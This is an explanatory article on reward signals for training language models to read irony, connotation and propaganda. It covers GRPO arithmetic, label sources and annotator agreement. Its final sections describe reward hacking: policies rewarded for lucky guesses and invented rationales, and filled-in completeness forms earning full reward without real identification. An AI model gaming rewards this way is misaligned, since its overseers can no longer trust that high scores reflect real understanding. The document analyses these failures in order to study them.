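# Reward signals for training AI models to interpret irony, connotation and propaganda

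## Why irony and connotation have no cheap check

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by grading its answers to prompts and adjusting the model so that answers with high grades become more likely. The model in training is the *policy*, the number an answer receives is the *reward*, and the program, person or other model that assigns the number is the *grader*. The method has helped most in mathematics and programming, where a program can grade an answer at almost no cost. Many questions about texts are harder to grade, such as whether a remark is ironic, what a verb implies about the person it describes, or whether a paragraph is propaganda. An answer to such a question is a *reading*, an interpretation assigned to a text, and no program can determine unaided whether a reading is right.

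Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example that is easy to check. The prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box, and a short script extracts the answer and compares it with 77. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A grader that compares an answer with a trusted reference, or runs a test on it, is a *verifier*, and training on its results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert recalls that the team behind the term originally meant to say "ground truth rewards". But a verifier doesn't need a single true answer, because many different programs can pass the same unit tests and earn the reward.

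Suppose the policy is asked whether the writer of "Great, another two-hour meeting." means it ironically. A script can compare the answer with a stored label, just as it compared a number with 77. Anyone can check 77 by adding up the primes again, but the label "ironic" records a reader's judgment, which the words alone can't confirm. A consultant who bills by the hour might mean the remark sincerely. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) discusses a nearly identical remark and calls it likely sarcastic if the speaker is known to dislike meetings or the context points that way.

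### Irony, sarcasm, connotation and propaganda techniques

Verbal irony is a gap between what the words literally state and what the speaker means. Most accounts treat sarcasm as verbal irony with a victim. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016) uses a dictionary definition of sarcasm, verbal irony intended to express contempt or ridicule, and adds that earlier work on detection often used "irony" and "sarcasm" interchangeably. According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), some linguists hesitate to draw an exact line between the two, while others reserve "sarcasm" for remarks with a specific target and a negative tone. Ironic remarks can also be neutral or express praise.

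Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected tweets that their own writers had labelled sarcastic, and a trained linguist sorted them into finer categories. A tweet counted as sarcasm if it contradicted the state of affairs and criticised an addressee, and as irony if it contradicted the state of affairs without obviously criticising one. By that rule, the meeting remark is irony when an employee mutters it to nobody in particular, and sarcasm when the same employee sends it to the manager who called the meeting. Of 777 tweets, the linguist classed 324 as sarcasm, 245 as irony, and the rest as satire, overstatement, understatement or rhetorical questions. Fewer than half were therefore sarcasm in the narrow sense. Whether a model is rewarded for answering "sarcastic" thus depends on the dataset's definition, even when readers don't disagree about the tweet.

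Words can carry connotations even when the writer means them literally. *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) defines connotations as the cultural and emotional associations that a word implies on top of its literal meaning. "The minister trimmed the budget" and "the minister slashed the budget" could both be literally true of the same cut, but "trimmed" suggests tidily removing what nobody needed, while "slashed" suggests a blade.

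*Trim* and *slash* differ in the implied size of the cut as well as in attitude. Merriam-Webster's definition of *trim* includes freeing something from excess, with "trim a budget" as an example, while its definition of *slash* includes "to reduce sharply". A reader who finds the sentence with "slashed" hostile may therefore be responding partly to size, and a supporter of small government could write "slashed" with pride. Connotation also varies with the audience. English for Journalists' *Loaded words* (2020) gives the example of "scheme", which means any plan in British English but suggests fraud to Americans.

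Much of this connotation comes from verbs. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) breaks a verb's connotation into parts: the writer's attitude towards the verb's subject and object, how those two regard each other, whether the event is good or bad for each, whether each has value, and each one's resulting state of mind. In the paper's example, "x violated y" casts x as an antagonist and y as a victim, and presupposes that y had value. On the same scheme, "slashed" plausibly casts the minister as an aggressor and the budget as worth protecting, though the sentence asserts neither.

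Near-synonyms usually differ in connotation. Allaway and McKeown checked 2,216 pairs of synonyms and found that 74.3% differed in at least one aspect of connotation. They used rules to derive their labels from older word lists, and most of the differences were between a neutral word and a slanted one. Few were between two words slanted in opposite directions.

A propaganda technique is a way of influencing an audience, so identifying one involves a claim about purpose. In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, a shared competition on news articles, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) start from a 1938 definition of propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" towards predetermined ends. They list 14 techniques, including appeals to fear, slogans and the straw man (replacing an opponent's claim with one that is easier to refute). The most common technique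 in their articles, by a wide margin, was *loaded language*, which means using words with strong emotional implications to influence an audience.

Connotation and propaganda meet in loaded language. News Literacy Matters' *what exactly is loaded language and how should journalists handle it* (2020) offers pairs such as "bureaucrat" and "public servant", and cites the pollster Frank Luntz's observation that people are more likely to oppose the estate tax when it is called the "death tax". "Slashed" has its connotation wherever it appears. Calling it loaded language adds the claim that the writer chose it to move the reader, which the sentence about the minister cannot show by itself. One loaded verb also doesn't make an article propaganda, since a sincere opponent of the cut would use the same word. Da San Martino and colleagues left out techniques that need outside sources to detect, such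 as card stacking, so their list favours techniques a reader can judge from the text alone.

### The label, the reasons and the interpretation

Suppose the policy must name the propaganda technique, if any, in "the minister slashed the budget". It might answer that this is loaded language, that "slashed" makes the cut sound violent when "reduced" would have been enough, and that the writer wants readers to think the minister is reckless. A reward could check the label ("loaded language"), the reasons for it, or the free-text interpretation of the writer's intent.

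A program can reliably check only the label. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the usual RLVR reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, software can establish that 0.5 and 1/2 are equivalent. No comparable routine can decide whether "the writer thinks the minister is reckless" is equivalent to "the writer regrets how deep the cut went". Counting shared words is also unreliable. If the original is a sarcastic remark about another two-hour meeting, the interpretation "It is great that there is another two-hour meeting" repeats nearly all of its words but reverses its meaning, while "I am sick of these" shares no words with it and may be exactly right.

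For the *iSarcasm* dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for a sarcastic tweet they had written, an explanation of why it was sarcastic, and a rephrasing that conveyed the same message without sarcasm. One user had called staring into the fridge without ever choosing anything "a cool way to diet", and explained that no real diet was involved. A verifier can check a model's answer against the label "sarcastic". A model's own explanation or rephrasing would be much better evidence of whether it understood the joke, but assessing either requires a grader that can understand the text.

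Even the label is a stored human judgement. For the propaganda corpus, two annotators marked each article independently, then met with a third person, a consolidator, to discuss the doubtful cases. Six trained professionals did this work, and the final corpus has 8,981 marked passages in 536 articles. The average agreement between an individual annotator and the final labels was 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The result is a *gold label*, the single label that a dataset treats as correct. Comparing an answer with it takes almost no effort because people have already done the annotation, but any mistakes they made carry over into the comparison. It also leaves open whether the author or the audience should decide what a passage means.

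A matching label is also weak evidence that a model has read a passage well, because a model that picks "ironic" or "literal" at random will be right half the time. A random guess at the sum of the primes below 20 will almost never be 77, so a correct answer to that question is much stronger evidence.

Chance inflates agreement between people in the same way, and *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

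$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In *iSarcasm*, 3,707 of the 4,484 tweets are not sarcastic, so a grader that always answers "not sarcastic" agrees with the tweets' authors on 83% of tweets but has a kappa of 0.

Correcting for chance can sharply lower agreement scores for connotation. When Allaway and McKeown compared their word list with the majority judgement of human annotators, the two agreed on 64.2% of labels on average, but kappa was only 0.368. Most disagreements were over whether a word was slanted at all, and agreement rose to 90% when they counted "neutral" as compatible with either direction. Rashkin and colleagues' paid online annotators also rarely chose opposite polarities, yet their agreement averaged only 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that handles more than two raters. People will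 mostly agree that "slashed" is not a compliment, but they may disagree about whether "trimmed" is neutral or mildly approving, so a stored label for it can look arbitrary.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Much current work uses *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, to update the policy based on rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO removes that model and instead compares the policy's answers with one another.

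The algorithm samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and the grader gives them rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$. Each answer then receives an *advantage*, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from $\mu$ over all $G$ answers.

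Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in that context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

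Suppose the prompt is the meeting remark, the gold label is "ironic", and we sample eight answers. Six answers are "ironic" and earn 1, and two are "literal" and earn 0. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each "ironic" answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, about +0.58, and each "literal" answer gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433, about −1.73. The advantages sum to zero across the group, so training pushes each of the two "literal" answers down three times as hard as it pushes each "ironic" answer up, even if the gold label is wrong and "literal" is correct.

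The six matching answers all get the same +0.58, regardless of their reasoning. One may be based on the observation that few people welcome two-hour meetings, and another on the claim that any sentence starting with "Great" is ironic. Training makes both rationales more likely because the verifier checks only the label.

When all eight answers earn the same reward, every $R_i - \mu$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct answers and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones, where $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With eight answers, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.43 when six are,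 0.33 when seven are and 0 when all eight are.

The loss is common. If a policy is correct with probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples will be all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At 95% accuracy and eight samples, about two groups in three give no training signal. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight give no signal, based on recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more.

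GRPO provides no learning signal when all the sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, which is awkward when only two answers are possible. Suppose a policy has come to label every remark ironic. All eight of its answers are correct on the meeting remark and wrong on a sincere one, so it learns nothing from either. GRPO can correct the habit only if the policy sometimes outputs "literal".

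Dividing by $\sigma$ has its own drawback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If seven of eight answers match, the one that differs gets an advantage of −2.65. The total update is still smaller than for a more divided group, according to Bay and Yearick's formula, but the division makes it larger relative to the updates from other prompts. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division for this reason.

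### Imitation and learned preferences

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses no reward. It trains the policy to reproduce complete example answers, so for the minister's budget example somebody has to write out the label, the reasons and the interpretation in full, whereas RLVR needs only the label. Lambert adds that fine-tuning on instructions usually goes through its data once or twice, while RLVR may revisit the same few items hundreds or thousands of times. The two methods are often used in sequence, as in *DeepSeekMath*, where GRPO started from a model already trained with SFT.

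A *reward model* can score the parts of an answer that a verifier has to ignore. Usually, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns from many such choices to score the preferred answer higher. It can then grade new answers, including their reasons and interpretations, without a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting and annotators' biases.

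GRPO can magnify small errors of that kind. Suppose eight answers about "slashed" are equally good, but the reward model gives 0.72 to the four longer ones and 0.70 to the four shorter ones. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if a verifier had marked four answers right and four wrong.

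## Choosing whose reading counts as correct

Before rewarding a policy for calling "Great, another two-hour meeting." ironic, somebody has to decide where the label "ironic" comes from. It could come from the person who wrote the remark, a vote among several readers, or trained annotators applying a written definition. A program could also collect remarks that their writers had tagged "#sarcasm". Alternatively, the dataset could record how many readers chose each label without picking one as correct. These sources often produce different labels for the same text, so the choice of source changes what the policy learns.

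### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Sarcasm is *intended* when the author means a remark sarcastically, and *perceived* when a reader takes it that way. Oprea and Magdy built *iSarcasm* to capture the intended kind. Each person who answered their survey linked to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey, and the researchers threw out any response completed in under three minutes. They received 1,236 responses. After these checks, and after a linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations, 777 sarcastic tweets remained.

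Labels from authors are hard to collect. One crowdsourcing platform yielded no usable responses, and Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped the survey because asking workers for links to their personal tweets broke its rules.

Oprea and Magdy then asked outsiders to label the test set. Three people judged each tweet, and the majority answer became the perceived label. Because people from different backgrounds can define sarcasm differently, the researchers chose annotators of the same gender and country. Even so, kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.36 to 0.39. The majority labels compare with the authors' labels as follows:

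| | Readers perceived sarcasm | Readers perceived none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author intended sarcasm | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author intended none | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%). They called 111 tweets sarcastic, but the authors had meant 50 of those (45%) sincerely. Readers and authors agreed on 83% of all tweets, with a kappa of about 0.51.

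Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels for sarcasm should not be trusted. The 30% is good evidence for that if the goal is to recover what authors meant. The 45% depends heavily on the ratio of sincere to sarcastic tweets, which was four to one. The readers saw sarcasm in 13% of the sincere tweets. With equal numbers of each, the same readers would be wrong about only 16% of the tweets they called sarcastic. In an ordinary Twitter feed, where sarcasm is rarer, they would be wrong about more than 45%. The counts are also small, and the table covers only 459 tweets, although the paper describes the test set as a fifth of the 4,484 tweets, or about 897.

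Some of the gap may come from missing context, because authors could submit replies but the dataset doesn't include the tweets they were replying to. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, gave writers and observers the same context. They described situations to 188 people, such as a friend called Steve giving you a watering can when you don't own any plants, and asked them to type a reply. After finishing all their replies, the writers rated how sarcastic each one was on a scale from 1 to 6. Four to six other people then read the same situations and rated the same replies. By the writers' ratings, 31% of the replies were sarcastic, compared with 34% by the observers' ratings, but the two groups may not have picked the same replies.

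Jang and Frassinelli also trained classifiers on each set of labels and measured their success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses sarcasm or finds sarcasm that isn't there. In all six comparisons, classifiers scored 0.03 to 0.05 higher with observers' labels than with writers' labels. The researchers suggest this is because a language model is itself an observer, with no access to a speaker's motives. Another possible explanation is that several people's ratings together contain less noise than one writer's rating. Either way, a policy would probably earn reward more easily with observers' labels, but that wouldn't show that it had become better at working out what people mean.

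### Hashtags and other automatic markers

Surveys are slow, but many authors have already labelled their own sarcastic remarks, with "#sarcasm" on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. A program can collect these remarks in enormous numbers at almost no cost. *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (2017) relies on the Reddit tag. In a manual check of 500 tagged and 500 untagged comments, 1% of the tagged ones weren't sarcastic and 2% of the untagged ones clearly were.

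The 2% error rate is large compared with the share of comments that carry the tag, which is about 0.25%. For every sarcastic comment with a tag there are roughly eight without, so the tag finds only about 11% of the sarcasm, as *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out. That figure is rough because the 2% rests on ten comments. The same paper notes that the tagged comments are essentially the ones their writers thought ambiguous enough to need a tag. None of the tweets in *iSarcasm* had a sarcasm hashtag. A policy rewarded for matching tags would earn nothing for recognising sarcasm that the writer thought too obvious to mark.

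Annotators often disagree with the tags as well. For the older Riloff dataset, researchers removed the hashtags from tweets and asked outsiders to judge the remaining text. Of the 831 sarcasm-tagged tweets that Oprea and Magdy could still retrieve, the outsiders had labeled 58% as not sarcastic. Some users may have added the hashtag because the words alone wouldn't convey the sarcasm. Others may have been talking about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

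The tweets without tags can cause another problem if they come from different places than the tagged ones. Models did suspiciously well on the Ptáček dataset, a popular hashtag collection whose sarcastic tweets came from all over the world and whose ordinary tweets came from users near Prague. In *Reactive Supervision*, Shmueli, Ku and Ray (2020) tested whether location explained this. When they kept the sarcastic tweets from their own collection but replaced the ordinary ones with Ptáček's, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 89.4%. A policy trained on such data could earn a high reward by detecting where a tweet came from instead of whether it was sarcastic.

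Their own method searches for replies that mention the sarcasm. A reply such as "I was just being sarcastic!" labels an earlier tweet by the same user as intended sarcasm, while "She was just being sarcastic!" labels someone else's tweet as sarcasm perceived by a reader. The program uses the pronoun and the order of speakers to work out which tweet the reply refers to, and discards the conversation if more than one tweet would fit. In 48 days it collected 10,300 tweets with intended sarcasm and 4,700 with perceived sarcasm. The researchers inspected 200 tweets for each type of pronoun and found 97% to 98.5% of the labels correct.

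Using participants' own comments as labels is cheap, and the participants know the conversation. But they only comment in certain situations, often after a misunderstanding. They may also write "I was just being sarcastic" to excuse a sincere remark that was badly received, and reading the thread can't rule that out.

Propaganda datasets can also be labelled automatically, and many older ones give every article the label of the outlet that published it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues object that propagandistic outlets sometimes publish objective articles to gain credibility, while respectable outlets sometimes push an agenda. A model trained on these labels could also learn to recognise an outlet's house style instead of propaganda.

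### What an author's history predicts

The choice of label also determines which evidence is useful. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, trained models to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic using only the author's earlier tweets. On the hashtag labels of the Ptáček dataset, the best of these models reached an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a model given only the tweet. On the annotators' labels of the Riloff dataset, the best history-only model reached 0.546, compared with 0.711 for the model given the tweet.

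Oprea and Magdy then relabelled the same 701 Riloff tweets according to their hashtags. The history-only models now scored between 0.77 and 0.83. The researchers concluded that an author's history predicts intended sarcasm but not perceived sarcasm. This is plausible because some people are often sarcastic, and a stranger reading one of their tweets doesn't know that.

The scores are weaker evidence than they seem, though. An author's old tweets can reveal that they live near Prague, which would inflate the score of 0.922. Relabelling the Riloff tweets avoids that problem but raises the share of sarcastic tweets from 27% to 58%. If the reported F1 scores are for the sarcastic class, that change alone would raise the score of a model that always answers "sarcastic" from 0.43 to 0.73. Hashtag labels also depend on who likes using hashtags, and earlier tweets might well predict that habit.

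### Majority votes and connotation frames

Most dataset creators pay several strangers to read each text, then keep the majority answer. EPIC, an English irony corpus, contains 3,000 posts with replies from Twitter and Reddit. According to *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025), 74 annotators made 14,172 judgements, with a median of five per item. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) reports that the annotators disagreed on 66% of the items.

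A majority label treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. It can also depend on who happened to vote. If 60% of all readers would call a remark ironic, a random group of five will still produce a majority for "literal" about 32% of the time.

There is no author to ask about a verb's general connotation, so readers are the only source. Rashkin and colleagues had crowd workers annotate 1,000 common verbs for their *connotation frames*, which divide what a verb implies into attitudes, effects, values and mental states. They labelled each of a frame's nine parts positive, neutral or negative. For "suffer", the writer's attitude is positive towards the agent (whoever suffers) and negative towards the object (what they suffer).

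Workers struggled to judge verbs in isolation, so the researchers put each verb into five simple three-word sentences and asked three workers about each sentence, which gave 15 judgements per verb. Pairs of workers chose the same label between 52% and 80% of the time, depending on the part of the frame. On the seven parts where workers could choose opposite polarities, pairs avoided doing so 92% to 98% of the time. These figures overstate agreement, because a worker who answered "positive or neutral" was counted as agreeing with either label.

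The researchers averaged the judgements on a scale from −1 to 1 and called anything above 0.25 positive. Four "positive" answers and eleven "neutral" ones average 0.27, so a verb can be labelled positive when most of its readers thought it neutral. Some parts of the frame also hardly vary. Over 90% of agents have positive value in the final labels, so a policy could collect most of the available reward by always answering "positive".

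The frames don't separately annotate the reader's attitude. Rashkin and colleagues assumed that a typical reader would adopt the attitude the writer implies, though they acknowledged that real readers differ. On that assumption, every reader of "the minister slashed the budget" would side with the budget. But someone who wants lower public spending may notice the writer's disapproval and still think better of the minister. A grader based on connotation frames could check whether a policy had identified the slant, but not how a particular audience would respond to it.

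### Trained annotators with a guideline

Detailed instructions can make annotators agree far more often. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *prescriptive* annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in a guideline, from *descriptive* annotation, in which they give their own opinions. The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets for hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.20 for the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 for the group that received only a short definition, and 0.78 for the group with a full guideline.

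The experiment was on hate speech, and irony may be harder to write rules for. Still, the third group's results suggest that a dictionary definition of sarcasm may not be enough guidance for annotators. The high agreement in the second group shows only that people can apply the same rule consistently, which they could also do with a bad rule. If a guideline said that every exaggerated compliment is ironic, annotators could agree perfectly and mislabel all the sincere ones.

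Propaganda research depends on this approach, partly because propagandists have little reason to label their own work and ordinary readers are unreliable judges. In early trials, Da San Martino and colleagues found that people rarely recognised propaganda when they agreed with it. In their 2019 scheme, professional annotators mark the exact passages that use any of 18 defined techniques. In the phrase "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting", for example, an annotator would mark the emotive words as loaded language.

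In the 2020 corpus, pairs of annotators worked separately, then met with a consolidator. The researchers measured agreement with gamma, which compares the positions and labels of the marked passages and equals 1 for a perfect match. Before the discussion, gamma for the two teams was 0.30 and 0.34 on which passages to mark, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Each annotator's original work had a gamma of 0.42 to 0.76 with the final passages from the discussion, or 0.39 to 0.74 when techniques were included.

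The later figures are higher partly because they compare the annotators' work with a version the annotators helped to write. They measure how much of each person's work was kept after the discussion. A second team would have to annotate the same articles and consolidate its annotations independently to test whether the final labels are reproducible.

Most of the disagreement came from passages that one annotator marked and the other missed. The teams discussed 11,122 of these and kept 5,921, or 53%. If each one corresponds to a separate passage in the final total of 7,485, nearly four-fifths of the gold labels were first marked by only one annotator. Since one trained annotator missed so many passages, both probably missed some others, and a policy that correctly marked one of those would lose reward.

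Annotating the full corpus of 451 articles took 395 hours, or about 53 minutes per article. For the test articles of the 2020 competition, Da San Martino and colleagues added another review by at least three experts who hadn't done the original annotation.

Annotators have also disagreed under later schemes. *ProBel* (2026) uses 23 techniques and reports a gamma of about 0.54 between individual annotators and the consolidated labels, in both Arabic and English. For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), annotators repeatedly practised and discussed labelling with 20 techniques. Their final agreement was an F1 of 0.63 for overlapping passages, measured on only 46 passages. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators agreed moderately on broad categories of propaganda in tweets but much less on specific techniques. They had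 to choose one technique per tweet even though many tweets contained several, so two annotators could choose different techniques and both be right.

### Keeping every reader's answer

*Perspectivism* is the view that differences between annotators are information worth keeping. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the older practice of assuming one true label and treating disagreement as noise. The simplest way to keep this information is a *soft label*, the distribution of readers' answers. If three of five readers call the meeting remark ironic, its soft label is 60% "ironic" and 40% "literal". Training can then reward a policy for predicting that split.

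Several datasets now publish the individual answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, included an irony dataset in nine languages with 94,342 judgements of 18,778 post-and-reply pairs. That is about five readers per pair, enough to show that people disagree but only enough for a crude estimate of how they divide. If the true split is 60 to 40, the measured percentage will typically be off by around 22 points with five readers and about five points with a hundred. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative distribution requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, and they cite a study of toxic language that recruited 641 people but showed them only 15 examples.

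A soft label also doesn't show why readers disagree. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer et al., 2026) separates two causes that call for different answers from a model. A text is *ambiguous* if readers lack information they need to interpret it. It is *polyphonic* if they understand it and still reach different, equally valid judgements. The meeting remark is ambiguous to a reader who doesn't know whether an exasperated employee or a consultant paid by the hour wrote it. "The minister trimmed the budget" may be polyphonic, since two people who know everything about the cut can differ over whether "trimmed" is approving.

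Some disagreement is error. An annotator may be tired, misread the instructions or click at random to finish sooner. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. That is too often to treat every minority answer as a considered opinion. But a careful reader who finds a remark borderline may also answer differently a week later.

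A three-to-two vote alone can't distinguish these causes, but dataset builders can partly separate them by collecting more evidence. They can tell readers who wrote the remark and see whether the disagreement shrinks, which would point to ambiguity. They can also ask the same person again a week later to see whether the answer changes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding control questions on which no reasonable person would disagree, so that researchers can remove inattentive annotators without removing everyone who holds an unusual view. If readers pass those checks, know the context and answer consistently, the remaining disagreement is probably real.

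### The case for each kind of label

The author's intention is the natural standard when the question is what somebody meant. Mistaking sarcasm for sincerity often reverses the message, and a company that wants to know whether customers like its product needs their actual opinion. The best objection is that the words may not contain enough evidence of the author's intention. Shmueli and colleagues give the example of "great friends i have!", a tweet that its author meant sarcastically but that could also be read as sincere. A policy rewarded for getting such cases right has to guess or rely on irrelevant clues that happen to correlate with the label. Context helps, but perhaps not enough. When Shmueli and colleagues gave a model the surrounding tweets, its accuracy rose from about 71% to 75%.

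Readers' perceptions matter more when the question is how people will take a remark. A writer checking a draft needs to know whether readers will find it sarcastic, even if the writer meant it sincerely. Oprea and Magdy likewise suggest perceived sarcasm as the target for detecting hate speech. But annotators are rarely the audience. Fleisig and colleagues describe them as intermediaries who read on behalf of the intended recipient and may understand a text differently from both the recipient and the sender. Datasets of perceived sarcasm therefore mostly measure the perceptions of paid strangers, who can be baffled by a joke that is clear to the friend it was written for.

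Perspectivists object to single labels because a majority vote systematically discards the views of smaller groups, whose members may know more about the text than everyone else does. Raters' backgrounds can affect their answers, so the majority also depends on whom the researchers recruited. The most serious objection to perspectivism is that somebody still has to decide which disagreements are legitimate. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, give the example of a painting of a bird, which one could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". With irony, it is much harder to tell which labels are reasonable. If a few readers find a sincere condolence message ironic, a soft label preserves their answer whether they noticed something subtle or weren't paying attention.

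For training, part of the dispute disappears if the prompt specifies whose reading to give. "Did the writer mean this sarcastically?" and "Would most readers take this as sarcastic?" are different questions, and their answers differ for 76 of the 459 tweets in the *iSarcasm* test set. If the only question in a dataset is "Is this sarcastic?", one of those answers has to be marked wrong. Including both questions makes it possible to reward a policy for answering each correctly.

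## Rewarding agreement with a human label

The simplest way to extend RLVR to irony or propaganda is to give the policy a point each time its answer matches the dataset's label.

*Reasoning Beyond Literal* (Cheshmi, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested this reward on posts that combine an image with text. The policy answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether a post was sarcastic, humorous, offensive or metaphorical. An answer earned one point for matching the label and another for putting its reasoning and conclusion inside the right tags.

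The policy was a small model with 3 billion parameters, and it didn't start from scratch. A 90-billion-parameter model first reasoned through the training posts in five steps, which included describing the image, reading the caption and looking for a mismatch between them. The researchers kept the examples that contained all five steps and reached the correct label, and used SFT to teach the small model to imitate them. Only then did they apply GRPO, with eight answers per post. The accuracies on the test posts were:

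| Training | Sarcasm | Humour | Offence | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 63.9% | 49.8% | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| SFT on labels alone | 82.0% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 59.7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 83.9% | 70.7% | 52.2% | 62.2% |
| GRPO alone | 72.2% | 65.9% | 48.3% | 59.2% |
| SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 86.8% | 78.9% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

GRPO added 3 to 8 points to a model that had already learned to reason about the posts. Without that earlier training, GRPO did worse than plain SFT on the labels for all four styles.

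The offence result is weak. Always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, so an accuracy of 59.5% is at most 9.5 points better than that and could be worse. The paper also reports F1 scores, some of which are impossible. Its best humour model has an accuracy of 80.7%, which limits F1 to about 0.89, but the reported F1 is 0.93.

Reasoning learned for one style sometimes helped with another. When the policy learned to reason about humour and then received GRPO on sarcasm labels, it reached 84.6% on sarcasm, compared with 86.8% when it learned to reason about sarcasm itself. Starting from metaphor gave 77.0%, and starting from offence gave 73.3%. Humour may have helped much more than offence because the large model's prompts for sarcasm and humour both included an instruction to look for incongruity between image and caption. The large model was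 also much less accurate on offence than on humour, so the filter probably kept fewer offence examples. Familiarity with the images can't explain the difference, because the humour and offence examples came from the same collection of memes.

Cheshmi and colleagues also tested whether mixing styles helps when the total amount of training data stays the same. A model trained on 5,000 sarcasm examples scored 80.3% on sarcasm, while one trained on 1,250 examples each of sarcasm, humour, offence and metaphor scored 83.9%. With the mixed data, the humour score rose by about 2 points, but offence fell by about half a point and metaphor by 3. Someone with few sarcasm labels could therefore reasonably add humour data, but has little reason to add metaphor data.

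### Lucky guesses and filled-in forms

A reward for matching a yes-or-no label also pays for guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) splits the probability of a correct answer, $p_q$, into two parts:

$$p_q = p_r + (1 - p_r)\,p_g.$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that the policy reasons its way to the answer, and $p_g$ is the probability that it reaches the answer another way when reasoning fails. Suppose the policy works out that "Great, another two-hour meeting." is ironic in 40% of its attempts and flips a coin in the rest. It is correct 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, and three in seven of its rewarded answers are lucky guesses.

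GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a lone correct answer among sixteen an advantage of about 3.9. When the policy nearly always misreads a remark, that answer may well be a guess, but training still strongly reinforces whatever rationale came with it.

A model's rationale for a correct label may be invented. *SarcasmReasoner* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of sarcasm in video clips, warns that a model can cite a mocking tone or an eye roll that isn't in the clip. It adds a separate reward for evidence, because a label match can't detect invented evidence.

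Format rewards are even easier to earn. *AVCORP* (2026) describes training a model to identify deceivers among four other agents whose roles are hidden. One reward was for completeness, which meant writing hypotheses about each agent and choosing "Good" or "Evil". Four of the five original rewards reached their maximum during training, and a model could earn the maximum for two of the five, including completeness, without identifying the deceivers. The revised version replaced those two with rewards that compare the model's judgements with the agents' real roles.

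Such a reward no longer affects GRPO once every answer earns it in full. That is fine for a rule about tags, since every answer then follows the rule, but it is a problem if the designers believed that a completed form showed careful thought.

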